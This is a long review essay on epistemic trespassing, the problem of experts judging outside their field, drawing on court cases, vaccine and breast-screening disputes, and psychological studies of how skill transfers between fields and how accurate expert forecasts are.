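In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a prisoner with HIV, tried to escape while officers were moving him between prisons, and spat twice in a guard's face. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have killed the victim. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but the court heard four witnesses as "experts on HIV", three of them for the prosecution. Paul Cameron, a psychologist with no training in medicine or the life sciences, testified that a person could catch the virus from being spat on. Lorraine Day, an orthopaedic surgeon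 who had been reading about AIDS on her own, said there were documented cases of this. Mark Dowell, an infectious diseases physician, put the possibility at "low but certainly not zero". The only defence expert, Richard Pollard, who directed a research programme on HIV, said that nobody had shown that saliva could transmit the virus, and that the virus is inactive in saliva. Three higher courts let the conviction stand.

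Satta doubts that a disclaimer from Cameron or Day would have solved the problem. Jurors listen for hours, and they will remember that the court presented someone as an expert more easily than which remarks came with a caveat. The rules of evidence make this worse, because American courts admit testimony on technical questions only if, among other conditions, the witness is a qualified expert. If a surgeon says "I'm no virologist, but..." and the judge lets her continue, a juror who knows the rules has some reason to think she is qualified after all. A television audience would have no such reason, because nothing requires guests on a news programme to stick to their subject.

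Satta also finds the guideline ambiguous. If a warning is meant to make trespassing acceptable, he thinks the guideline is wrong about trials. If a warning is only meant to make trespassing less bad, the guideline resembles advice to hit-and-run drivers to phone for an ambulance as they leave, which they should do, though they shouldn't be leaving. The guideline is still useful to a witness who strays out of her field by accident and needs to correct the mistake.

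American lawyers and scholars have paid more attention to experts' methods than to whether the experts belong to the right field, partly because the Supreme Court's leading decision on expert evidence, *Daubert* (1993), was about methods. Satta wants them to look at both. The parties pay their own experts, who may be tempted to say whatever helps the side that hired them, so he gives everyone in the courtroom something to do:

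- Judges should refuse to admit experts whose evidence would involve significant trespassing, and should stop the others when they stray.
- Litigators shouldn't call trespassers themselves. They should object when the other side's experts trespass and, if the judge has let a trespasser testify, use cross-examination to expose it.
- Jurors should count trespassing as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt what the witness says. It suggests that the witness is less reliable and less trustworthy than a proper expert. It may also mean that no proper expert was willing to say the same thing.

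The last inference is clever because it lets a juror learn something from a trespasser without knowing any science. If the prosecution has to ask an orthopaedic surgeon about virology, perhaps virologists declined to testify.

Following this advice wouldn't necessarily have saved Weeks. If the judge had excluded Cameron and Day, the jury would still have heard Dowell, who had the right speciality and wouldn't rule out the danger. Satta suspects Dowell of a subtle kind of trespassing, because the record doesn't show that he had ever done research on HIV, but thinks the judge was right to admit Dowell's testimony. The jury would have had to choose between Dowell and Pollard, who both treated infectious diseases. Pollard was better qualified, but this is harder to notice than the fact that a psychologist isn't a virologist.

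### Whether listeners can tell

DiPaolo's argument depends on novices being vulnerable. If they could easily tell when experts had left their field, they could discount what they heard, and trespassing would do little damage. *Advocacy* argues that novices can't easily tell, because it takes expert knowledge to judge where a scientist's expertise ends. Even the climate scientists interviewed for the paper found this hard to judge. A doctorate separates an expert from a well-read layperson, but it is less clear what it entitles someone to say about a neighboring field.

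Satta is more optimistic. He argues that judges, litigators and jurors can often identify moderate and severe trespassing from information that courts routinely provide, such as a witness's credentials and track record. Expertise usually takes specialized training or experience, which tends to be documented.

He draws on a line of work that began with Goldman's five kinds of evidence that novices can use when experts disagree. They can see which expert argues better and has answers to the other's objections. They can find out how many other experts agree with each side, and how "meta-experts", including the institutions that award degrees, rate each expert. They can also look for interests that might bias an expert and check how often each has been right before.

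Levy accepts that these are the right things to look for, and that people do look for them, but he argues that using them well enough to settle a serious dispute takes the expertise that novices lack. A well-prepared debater will sound better than a genuine expert who isn't used to debating, so a layperson who judges by the arguments may side with the debater. Counting the experts on each side may not settle the matter either. People who deny climate change often concede that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. Outsiders will find this hard to answer, because healthy sciences involve a lot of deference too. A biologist may rely on the theory of evolution throughout her work without being an expert on it.

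The other kinds of evidence have similar problems. Credentials don't settle a dispute in which both sides have them, and Seitz had better ones than most climate scientists. Oil money can bias research, but so can climate scientists' need for grants and desire for prestige, and it takes some knowledge of how science works to see why oil money is more worrying. Track records help only where success is easy to see. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not that she needed them. Experts disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the number of deaths, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure.

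Levy concludes that novices who try to settle such disputes are doing something very like trespassing. They aren't strictly trespassers, because they aren't experts, but if experts are unreliable outside their field, novices have even less reason to trust themselves. He applies the same argument to novices who try to spot trespassers, since they would have to know where one field ends and another begins, and whether skills from the first are useful in the second.

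This conflicts with Satta's view, but less than it first appears to. Levy is mainly interested in disputes that have gone on for years, and he remarks that people have usually already applied the easy checks, so the disputes that remain are bound to be hard. But nobody needs to know virology to see a problem with Lorraine Day, who admitted in court that she had no formal training in infectious diseases. Levy's argument seems too strong for such blatant cases. It is more convincing about someone like Dowell, and Satta doesn't claim that jurors can reliably catch subtler trespassing.

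The jury's verdict should still worry Satta. The jurors heard about Day's lack of training and Pollard's years of research, and they convicted anyway. People may be able to spot a trespasser but fail to do so, or not care, and it would take experiments to find out how often they notice which expert is relevant. Jurors also get help that the public doesn't, because they hear from both sides and a lawyer has every incentive to point out that the surgeon isn't a virologist. The scientists who received Seitz's letter had only the letter and what came with it. On DiPaolo's account, it is enough that listeners often fail to know better and that the expert can foresee this, even if they could have known better.

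### Whether authority depends on the public

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025), in *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy*, argue that nobody has expert authority on matters that affect the public unless the relevant public trusts them. They reject the view, assumed so far in this report, that experts have authority in one field and lack it in another regardless of what their listeners think.

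Giubilini and colleagues begin with a disagreement about vaccinating children. In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for healthy 12- to 15-year-olds. It thought the medical benefit was too small, given the uncertainty about heart muscle inflammation, a possible side effect. Officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did recommend it. A few days later the British government authorized it too, after also considering matters such as disruption to schools. Giubilini and colleagues point out that Goldman's advice would have done little for a parent trying to choose between the two groups of experts, because both had good credentials and comparable records, and few parents could have assessed the data.

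Giubilini and colleagues argue that experts can't just be the people who know the truth about a subject. If they were, novices would have to know the truth already to identify them, and so wouldn't need them. They conclude that an expert must be someone whose knowledge and skills warrant the public's trust, which can't be determined without considering the relationship between the expert and the public. They don't think that being trusted makes someone trustworthy. Experts must also be honest about uncertainty, the values behind their advice and the limits of their expertise. The British committee did well by this standard because it said it was judging mainly from a health perspective.

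Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that authority concerns what people ought to believe, whether or not they believe it. Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. If public trust conferred authority, he asks, would creationists and Darwinists both be authorities as long as enough people trusted each? It would also be hard to say what is wrong when people stop trusting public health experts, because those experts would have lost their authority and nobody would be ignoring an expert.

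Watson allows for a more charitable reading, on which a person's expertise is objective and only their authority depends on whether the public sees reasons to trust them. He still thinks this reading gives the public too large a role, because experts earn their authority through long training and the scrutiny of their peers, and the approval of outsiders adds nothing to it. When experts in the same field disagree, as they did about the children's vaccine, he thinks everyone should suspend judgment, so a parent shouldn't side with whichever committee seems more open.

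Watson has the stronger argument. Giubilini and colleagues are right that novices can't identify experts by checking who knows the truth, but it doesn't follow that being an expert depends on being recognized as one. DiPaolo's account also needs something like Watson's view, because saying that people trusted Seitz too much about the climate requires a standard for how much trust he deserved, and his admirers can't set that standard.

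The two sides also disagree about whether openness makes people trust experts more. Watson doubts it. When hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, many readers mistook normal scientific practice for fraud. In another of his examples, British consumers became less confident that a genetically modified food was safe after hearing that the government was satisfied with it. Giubilini and colleagues can point to a dengue vaccine that some countries introduced between 2015 and 2017, although a group of experts had warned about its risks. The predicted harm occurred, and trust in vaccines generally collapsed in the affected communities. Both sides could be right, since admitting doubts may reduce trust in experts somewhat at first, while hiding them risks a much larger loss later.

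Watson agrees with Levy that no checklist will solve the novice's problem. He suggests that people rely on experts they already know and trust in fields close to the one they are asking about. A patient who can't assess an oncologist's claim might ask her family doctor, who can't treat the cancer but has a fair idea of which oncologists to believe. People without such a contact may have to suspend judgment. The suggestion is sensible, but it only works if experts can judge neighboring fields soundly, and Ballantyne's warning gives them a reason to hesitate.

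## The view that crossing fields is often justified

In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson argues that experts can often judge neighboring fields soundly. He objects that Ballantyne treats any expert who enters another field like a stranger in a Western who rides onto a ranch and has to explain himself to an armed owner. Watson prefers to compare experts to farmers with adjoining land. A farmer who notices pests in the next field can walk over and tell the owner, who is glad to hear it. Watson calls this "boundary crossing" and reserves "trespassing" for crossings that are at fault.

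### Neighboring fields

In Watson's main example, a hematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) in charge of a patient's care asks an oncologist for advice about the patient's cancer. The oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. But transplant patients need good nutrition, and this patient either can't absorb food properly or can't get enough of it, so the hematologist decides against the transplant, overruling a cancer specialist on the treatment of cancer. Watson thinks she acted responsibly, because she has the fuller picture of this patient and the two doctors share a conceptual framework, including how organ systems work and how patients' circumstances affect their care. She doesn't need any of the defences that Ballantyne rejects, such as dismissing oncology or claiming that her work on blood has made her an oncologist.

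Watson is persuasive about the hematologist, but it isn't clear that Ballantyne would disagree. Trespassing requires a lack of competence, and the hematologist seems to have the competence she needs, since any doctor could understand the problem with the patient's nutrition. The case would be harder if she thought the oncologist had misjudged how the cancer would respond to a transplant. The shared framework would help her follow the oncologist's reasoning, but it might not help her tell which of them was right.

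Watson also cites studies in which team-based medicine cut errors by around 20% and deaths by 15% to 50%, depending on the hospital unit. He takes this as evidence that boundary crossing improves care. But teamwork also includes specialists sharing information, and the figures don't separate the effects of that from the effects of specialists overruling each other.

He distinguishes neighbors from trespassers by how far an expert's competence in her own field amounts to competence on the question at hand. A hospital attorney can speak with authority about the criteria for brain death, because attorneys help draft the hospital policies that contain them. The same attorney would become a trespasser if she went on to recommend a sedative. A neurosurgeon can correct a junior palliative care doctor who has miscalculated a dose of painkiller, even though pain relief is the junior doctor's speciality.

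Some people in neighboring fields know each other's work well. An estate agent who has watched many buyers apply for mortgages can spot a mistake in the paperwork, and the lender would be foolish to ignore her. Others know little about each other's work but share a project, like the trades that build a skyscraper. A plumber may not be able to judge a building's design, but she can tell the architect that the pipes won't fit.

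A novice would find the test difficult to apply, because it takes some knowledge of both fields to see how much they overlap on a particular question. Two of Watson's examples show the problem. A family doctor who tells patients that vaccines don't cause autism isn't an expert in virology or epidemiology, but Watson thinks she speaks with authority, because she can read the research and knows whom to trust about it. Andrew Wakefield, the gastroenterologist whose fraudulent 1998 paper linked the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, was trespassing, because he used his standing as a doctor to speak as if he were an immunologist. But to a parent in 1999, Wakefield's expertise might easily have looked closer to the question than the family doctor's, because he was a qualified doctor with a research paper and a speciality that overlaps somewhat with immunology.

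Watson again recommends asking experts from nearby fields, but here he wants the parent to consult several, a group he calls a "council of trust". A medical researcher could have said that this was only one study and that scientists usually wait for more. An immunologist could have added that Wakefield wasn't an immunologist, and that he objected only to the combined vaccine and favoured giving the three vaccines separately. Watson thinks this would have reassured the parent long before the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

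Watson admits that such councils have limits. Some fields, such as topology, a branch of mathematics, have few experts in neighboring fields who could check their work. People also tend to choose advisers who already share their views.

A simpler difference the parent could have noticed is that the family doctor was repeating what nearly all the relevant experts said, while Wakefield was contradicting them. Much of her authority seems to come from knowing whom to believe, and little of it from any overlap between general practice and virology.

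### Knowing whom to defer to

Levy and Varley argue that outsiders often have the relevant skills and evidence but must also know how and to whom to defer, and they treat this knowledge as central. Someone defers, in their sense, if she takes the experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously and is suitably cautious about dissenting, but still makes up her own mind, so she can defer to experts and still disagree with them.

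Levy and Varley call a good sense of these limits "the guardrails". They think this sense is largely know-how gained through long experience in a field, and that trespassers almost always lack it.

Reading up on the guardrails isn't enough because, as Levy argued in an earlier paper, only an insider can judge how far experts should rely on one another. An outsider can fairly easily learn that neuroscientists should defer to the physicists who refine brain scanners, but not how much weight a neuroscientist should give to findings from another field.

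Pauling is a plausible example. He knew the trials on colds, but he may not have grasped how wary medical researchers are of a striking result from a single unusual trial. This would also explain why he felt so well prepared. Outsiders will probably hear eventually about an important paper they missed, but they may never find out that they give a famous paper twice the weight that insiders do.

The difficulty with this account is that people who learn a field's habits of trust also learn its mistakes. If geologists had wrongly rejected an idea, those with the best sense of what dissent the field accepts might be the slowest to reconsider it. The value of caution about dissent therefore depends on how likely the consensus is to be right.

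### Questions that nobody has settled

Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, explain when a consensus deserves this protection. The two philosophers wrote in the first months of COVID-19, when many people were telling everyone except epidemiologists to keep quiet. They agree that non-experts should defer on climate change and vaccines, because many different kinds of people have tested those conclusions from different directions over many years. Nobody had yet had time to do this for COVID-19, so agreement among epidemiologists in the spring of 2020 could have been groupthink. Researchers didn't know what proportion of infected people had no symptoms, so they couldn't say how deadly the virus was.

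The experts didn't agree anyway. Neil Ferguson, whose team's models shaped the British response, thought that without drastic measures the virus would kill tens of millions of people. John Ioannidis, one of the most cited medical researchers in the world, wanted better data before governments imposed anything so costly. Levy and Savulescu consider three ways in which an outsider might respond to such a dispute:

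- She could try to work out who is right. They think this is the worst option, because it takes exactly the expertise she lacks.
- She could split the difference. Sometimes this is worse than either side's advice. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient needs antibiotics, both may think half a dose is the worst choice of all.
- She could try to identify the more reliable expert. But Ferguson and Ioannidis both had outstanding credentials.

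Governments had to decide regardless, and Levy and Savulescu think the least bad option was to follow their established scientific advisers. But whether to lock down a country depends on what a lockdown does to jobs, schooling and mental health as well as on epidemiology, so economists, psychologists and others also had relevant expertise. Levy and Savulescu say these experts had an obligation to question the policy, because that is how a reliable consensus comes about.

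Ethicists also had a part, because the British models counted every life equally, while many ethicists would rather count years of life. Suppose one policy would save a person with 50 years left to live and another would save a person with five. The two policies are equally good if we count lives, but the first is ten times better if we count years. Levy and Savulescu say that epidemiologists are no better placed than others to choose between these methods, though they don't say which is right.

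They leave matters specific to epidemiology to epidemiologists, but not mathematical modelling, because they think people in several disciplines are competent to question a model. That goes rather far, since a physicist might find an error in the equations without knowing whether the assumptions about how the virus spreads are realistic.

Their own paper shows how easily a careful outsider can go wrong. As evidence that recessions kill people, it cites estimates that the one after 2008 caused at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than a quarter of a million extra cancer deaths. Yet experts disagree about the recession's overall effect on deaths, as Levy himself pointed out four years later. The estimates may be right, but the 2020 paper doesn't mention the dispute, which someone with a sense of the guardrails would know about.

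Trespassers may also borrow the argument. Frederick Seitz could have said that he was only testing an unsettled science, and the merchants of doubt mostly argued the same thing. Levy and Savulescu can reply that the obligation to question has a time limit. They think outsiders were once right to second-guess climate science too, but that this stopped being true long ago. A layperson can't check the physics of the atmosphere but can find out whether researchers from many fields have been testing a claim for decades. This check is easier to apply than Watson's test, though people will still disagree about borderline cases.

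### Who decides who owns a question

All these proposals assume that somebody can say which group has the expertise on a given question. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks this is the main weakness of the idea of trespassing. His Noahpinion essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* starts with Richard Dawkins, whom Ballantyne accuses of trespassing on the philosophy of religion. Smith doesn't admire Dawkins, but he points out that Dawkins gave up biology and has spent more than a decade writing about religion, so perhaps he is now a scholar of religion. Philosophers of religion disagree, but Smith asks why they should decide, when clergy might claim to know more about God and sociologists more about what religion does to people. Several readers later told him that many scholars in religious studies regard philosophers of religion as trespassers.

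In practice, Smith argues, an expert is someone whom other experts accept as one. This often works well, but it also allows what he calls epistemic squatting, in which a group claims a field, vouches for its own members and uses social disapproval to keep critics out, without having the competence it claims. He thinks two groups have done this:

- String theorists, in his view, spent decades promising experimental tests of their theory that never came.
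- The "freshwater" school of American macroeconomics built models that bore little resemblance to real economies and won Nobel Prizes for them. According to Smith, it then gave governments very bad advice during and after the 2008 financial crisis.

Squatting is easiest where no outside test can show that the group is wrong. Chemistry has such a test, because chemists can get useful results with chemicals and teach other people to do the same, and cranks can't. Smith doubts that literature, religion or philosophy has any test as objective.

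Ballantyne could answer that he defines expertise by competence, not membership. On that definition, squatters aren't experts, however many prizes they have, and an outsider who sees through them has the relevant competence, so isn't trespassing. This answer preserves the definition but doesn't help anyone apply it. A listener who wants to know whether Dawkins is competent on religion has to ask someone, and the obvious people to ask are those whose authority is in dispute. Satta recommends checking credentials, but members of the field provide the training and award most of the honours, so credentials can't show whether those members know anything about their subject.

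Smith's own examples also partly support Watson. Most of the scholars who exposed the two groups, such as the physicist Lee Smolin and the economist Paul Krugman, came from adjacent fields. Smith adds that other economists had accurately criticized the freshwater models for years, with little effect until somebody took the case to the public.

Smith also accuses Ballantyne of counting the harms of trespassing and ignoring its benefits. William Gosset, who worked for a brewery, made important contributions to statistics. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued early in the pandemic that people should wear masks, while health authorities were advising otherwise, and the authorities later adopted her view. Smith also cites a study in which researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough that people would wear it. Each group came up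 with more novel ideas for the other two groups than for its own.

Smith criticizes Ballantyne for relying on anecdotes, but the examples of Gosset and Tufekci are anecdotes too, and nobody knows how many brewers and journalists have been confidently wrong about other fields. The study is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. A novel idea for a knee pad may be a bad one, but a skater can test it by wearing the pad, as Aristotle's customer could test a shoe. The public can't test an outsider's claim about a virus this way.

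### The breast-screening dispute

Canadian doctors have had a long argument of this kind about mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Until recently, the government-funded Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care wrote the national guidelines on screening. In 2018 it recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. In *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* (2022), Appavoo, a radiologist at the University of Alberta, accuses the panel of epistemic trespassing. Appavoo notes that the group behind the breast guideline had a kidney specialist as its chair and no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. Specialists could comment only through an emailed form.

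Appavoo thinks this led the panel to trust a bad trial. The Canadian National Breast Screening Study was one of the few randomized trials to look specifically at women in their forties, and it found no benefit from mammograms. The trial was supposed to assign women at random, in equal numbers, to a mammogram group and a comparison group, but 19 of the 24 women who turned out to have late-stage cancer were in the mammogram group. Random assignment would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction about three times in a thousand. People who saw the trial firsthand have since said that staff at some sites steered women with symptoms towards the mammogram group, which would make screening look useless or even harmful. A 1997 review did not settle the matter because it covered only three of the 15 sites and did not interview the staff.

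The panel kept specialists out to avoid conflicts of interest. When imaging experts signed an open letter against the 2018 guideline, the panel's chair replied that "They earn a living carrying out imaging services" and that some also had income from equipment makers. A radiologist can also be biased without being greedy. Someone who spends a career finding cancers early will remember the patients this saved, and may think less about the women who had a needless biopsy or were treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

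The panel also had a defensible reason for relying on old trials. Appavoo complains that it ignored a large Canadian study from 2014, in which women in their forties who attended screening were 44% less likely to die of breast cancer. But the study did not assign women to screening at random, so those who attended may have been healthier or more careful to begin with. Pauling and Cameron's cancer study had the same weakness.

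Appavoo replies that Canadian specialists have little to gain from more screening because their waiting lists are so long, and that the chair attacked the critics' motives without answering their points. This is a fair complaint, but Appavoo also suggests that the government had its own motive, because it pays for both the screening and the panel, and compares the panel's methods to the tobacco industry's. That is also an argument about motives, and Appavoo doesn't show that the government influenced the guideline.

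It is hard to say who was trespassing on whom, because the question is hybridized. Judging whether 19 against five is suspicious takes statistics, which the panel's methodologists should have been able to handle. Radiologists are better placed to know how a screening clinic works and how much a modern machine can detect. Neither group has special authority on how many needless biopsies are worth one life saved. Kidney doctors and radiologists are also neighbors by Watson's standard, since they share a framework for caring for patients, but this did not make them trust each other. Perhaps the panel could have let specialists present and challenge the evidence without giving them a vote. That would have addressed most of its worry about conflicts of interest and some of Appavoo's worry about ignorance.

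In the end, politicians settled the dispute. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force* that the federal government suspended the panel in March 2025 and has since replaced it with a new advisory committee. Manitoba will lower its screening age to 40 on 31 December 2026. Gerrard (2026), in *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40*, quotes a breast cancer survivor who welcomes the change but wonders whether the province has the machines and staff for it. Quebec has put off extending its programme even to women aged 45 to 49. Della Corte (2026), in *Cancer du sein*, quotes a critic of the delay who says that every other province and territory already allows screening from 40 or is about to. The specialists have clearly won the political argument, but this doesn't prove that they read the evidence better than the panel did.

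### What the defenders concede

These authors all think there are limits on what experts may say about other fields. Watson considers Ballantyne's easements the right arrangement for outsiders from distant fields. He describes InnoCentive, a company that posts unsolved technical problems online for anyone to attempt. Outsiders, including a lawyer who specialized in chemical patents, solved just over a third of the first 21 problems. But experts check each proposal before anyone uses it, and they judge only whether the idea works, so nobody has to trust the lawyer's claims about chemistry.

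Levy and Varley concede even more. If outsiders often have the skills and evidence but almost never the know-how, then almost no trespassing is justified, which is close to Ballantyne's original view. Levy and Varley disagree with him mainly about what trespassers lack.

Watson also agrees with DiPaolo that trespassing is worst when experts exploit their standing with people who can't check what they say. In his work as an ethics consultant at two hospitals, he is careful to keep his recommendations separate from medical and legal advice.

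Smith grants that cranks who played down the virus or campaigned against vaccines did real harm, but he has no method for telling them apart from Tufekci before the evidence comes in. It would help to know how often skill in one field carries over to another. Smith expects the answer to vary a great deal between pairs of fields, and he notes that Ballantyne describes only one experiment on this.

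## How well skill in one field predicts skill in another

Smith is a little unfair here. Ballantyne describes only one experiment at length, but he mentions several others. Psychologists have been running such experiments for more than a century to study transfer of learning, the use of knowledge or skill from one setting in another. If skill transferred easily, a good chemist who read the vitamin C trials carefully would judge them almost as well as a doctor, and the defence Ballantyne expects to hear most often from trespassers would usually succeed. The experiments suggest that skill transfers less than people expect, although outsiders sometimes do surprisingly well.

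### Experiments on transfer

In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd reported an experiment in which two groups of boys threw darts at a target under water. Water bends light, so an object below the surface isn't quite where it appears to be. Only one group had learned the theory of refraction. Judd gave no figures, but he reported that the two groups did about equally well with the target twelve inches down. When the depth changed to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept missing.

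Ballantyne describes a 1941 repeat of the experiment, in which ninety boys in Cincinnati fired an air gun at an underwater target. Thirty got no explanation, thirty read a short account of refraction, and thirty read the same account with an added sentence on how deeper water displaces the image further. The three groups needed an average of 9.1, 8.5 and 7.7 shots to master the task at six inches, and then 6.0, 5.4 and 4.6 at two inches. Ballantyne concludes that the boys who knew about refraction transferred their knowledge to the new depth. If they did, the effect was small, because they were already slightly ahead at six inches and all three groups improved by about three shots at two inches. Only the boys who had read the added sentence beat the untaught group at the new depth by a margin that luck would rarely produce, so the principle seems to have helped most when the boys were also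 told how depth affects the image.

The boys' tasks were also very similar, with the same gun and the same tub. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people could apply a solution from a more distant field, from war to medicine. Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its way. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Fewer than one student in ten thought of this without help.

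In one of their experiments, students first memorized three stories. Two were irrelevant, but in the third a general captured a fortress by splitting up his army and sending small groups down many mined roads at once, which is the solution to the tumour problem in a different setting. The students then tried to solve the tumour problem. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the answer. Without this hint only 3 of 15 did, and two of those three said they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups had remembered the general's story equally well. Bauernschmidt later repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

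So the students had the knowledge they needed and could use it, but they didn't notice that it was relevant. This is a point in favour of Ballantyne's easements, because an outsider working alone may have the right idea and never see where it applies, whereas a colleague in the other field can supply the hint.

An idea from elsewhere can also get in the way. Students who had read the general's story proposed fewer alternative treatments for the tumour than students who hadn't. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak made students solve the general's problem for themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending the soldiers in small groups down one road, one after another, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That treatment wouldn't work, since the healthy tissue would receive the same dose as the tumour. (They may not all have believed in it,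 because the instructions told them to write down every idea.)

Ballantyne mentions a simpler example of the same problem, which some researchers call overzealous transfer. Experimenters included this question among ordinary school mathematics problems: "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship ..." About three quarters of the pupils gave a number. One who answered 36 said it was easy because he only had to add. If Pauling expected trials on people to repeat as reliably as measurements on a compound, he made a much more sophisticated version of this mistake.

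### Historians outside their period

Outsiders did much better in a study of how historians read. For *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked eight historians and eight very good high school students to think aloud while they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolution began. Four of the historians specialized in American history. The other four worked on subjects such as medieval Judaism and Japan, and some of them remembered little more about the Revolution than they had learned at school. Wineburg wrote in a 1992 account for the American Historical Association that these four averaged only 35% on a quiz from a school textbook, with questions such as "What was Fort Ticonderoga?"

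They still read the documents like historians. They first checked who had written each one, whereas the students usually read from top to bottom. When Wineburg asked everyone to rank the documents by trustworthiness, the average correlation between two historians' rankings was 0.65, compared with 0.14 for two students'. All eight historians and none of the students gave first or second place to the diary of a British officer who admitted losing control of his men. The historians put a textbook extract last, below a passage from a novel, and with good reason, since it contradicted the eyewitnesses on both sides. Three students put it at or near the top.

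So some skills carry over, at least between periods of history. *2 Texts, 3 Readers* supports this with a much smaller study. Two historians each read a document central to their own work and one that the other had chosen, while a third read both. The paper concludes that historians have a general knowledge of how to read documents, which it distinguishes from their expertise on a topic.

The specialists still saw things that the others missed. One document, a letter sent to London after the battle, described Massachusetts as "refusing with her sister colonies a submission to slavery". A historian of Native America who knew the period took this as an appeal to the other colonies, because he had read a book about how hard it was to keep them together. The medievalist had answered no more than a third of the quiz questions correctly, but he read the letter well, noticing that it blamed the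 government while expressing loyalty to the king. He had no way to see the appeal to the other colonies, though, because nothing in the letter mentions disunity among them.

This is one of Ballantyne's three kinds of trespassing case, in which the outsider has the skills but lacks the evidence, and it shows that such a person can be well worth listening to. However, the historians had some help, because Wineburg had already chosen eight documents that mattered and gave them to everyone. An expert who enters a new field also has to find the documents, and she may not know which famous ones the specialists stopped trusting years ago.

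### Near and far transfer

The medievalist may have done well where most of the students without a hint failed because "transfer" covers several different things. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame a century of disagreement on researchers who compared experiments without saying what kind of transfer they meant. They sort the experiments along nine dimensions. Three describe what someone transfers, including how general the skill is and whether the person has to recognize unprompted that it applies. The other six describe how much the context where the skill is used differs from the one where it was learned, in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. Transfer is called "near" when the contexts are similar and "far" when they are not.

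The scheme helps explain some odd results. Gick and Holyoak's problem was far from the story in subject but near in most other ways, since the students worked on it a few minutes later in the same kind of session. A study of Brazilian children, which Ballantyne mentions, is almost the reverse. The children could work out prices correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but they couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school, where the arithmetic was nearly the same but the setting and purpose were different. The hint about the general's story helped so much because the students no longer had to recognize the connection themselves.

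Pauling's move from chemical bonds to colds was a far transfer in subject and purpose, and nobody hinted that his earlier skills would apply. But he was still reading scientific papers and weighing numbers, which made the transfer less far. Barnett and Ceci think there is good evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that nobody has tested the conditions that matter most for many important questions. They therefore think it is misguided to look for a single figure for the size of far transfer.

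Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined many earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments, on whether demanding mental activities improve people's thinking in general. The best-studied activity is working-memory training, in which people practise holding information in mind. It improved performance on other memory tests by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small but real gain. On tests less like the training, such as reasoning and language, the apparent gain was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to 0.01 once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and counted only trials in which the comparison group also did something engaging, to rule out a placebo effect. Adding studies of video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games did not change the result.

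Gobet and Sala report in *Cognitive training* that the whole analysis covered 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. They also answer an objection close to Barnett and Ceci's. A group of 48 researchers had argued that training programmes should not be lumped together because each has its own effects. Gobet and Sala reply that this hypothesis failed, because the programmes' results varied no more than they would by chance if no programme had any far-transfer effect. To show how easily chance can mislead, they use a made-up set of 30 studies on job satisfaction from a statistics textbook. A computer drew the correlations at random around a single true value, yet they run from –0.10 to 0.56 and seem to depend on the workers' ages and the size of the organization.

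This is convincing about training programmes, but the participants in these studies mostly took short courses and then sat tests of general ability. None of them spent thirty years becoming a chemist and then tried to interpret a medical trial, and nobody could run that experiment. The meta-analyses do undermine the idea that hard intellectual work in one field makes someone better at thinking about everything. Lessons in critical thinking have a similar problem. Ballantyne quotes the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who says that what students gain from them mostly stays in the setting where they learned it.

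Yet some people do excel in several fields, as Pauling did. Sala and colleagues accept this but attribute it to general ability rather than transfer. They think people with high general ability learn faster than others, whatever they study. For a listener, success in one field could therefore be a sign of skill in another even if nothing transferred between them, just as playing basketball is a sign of height although it doesn't make people taller.

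A sign of ability can still be a poor guide to performance, because specialization matters a lot even within a single field. Sala and colleagues cite evidence that experts do noticeably worse when they move to a different part of their own subject. In one of the studies they cite, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) compared chess masters who specialized in different openings. Players remembered positions and solved problems from their own specialities as well as players about one standard deviation stronger did with unfamiliar ones. The drop in performance is probably larger for someone who moves to another field, such as a chemist who takes up medicine.

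### When specialists have no advantage

All this assumes that the specialists are good at what they do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested that assumption for political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He usually asked them for the probability of each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying the same. The experts answered questions both within their own speciality and outside it, where Tetlock called them dilettantes.

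He scored them on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and she discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. On both measures the specialists did no better than the dilettantes. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read short briefings, but worse than simple statistical rules. How they thought mattered more than whether they were specialists. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many small ones, and did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

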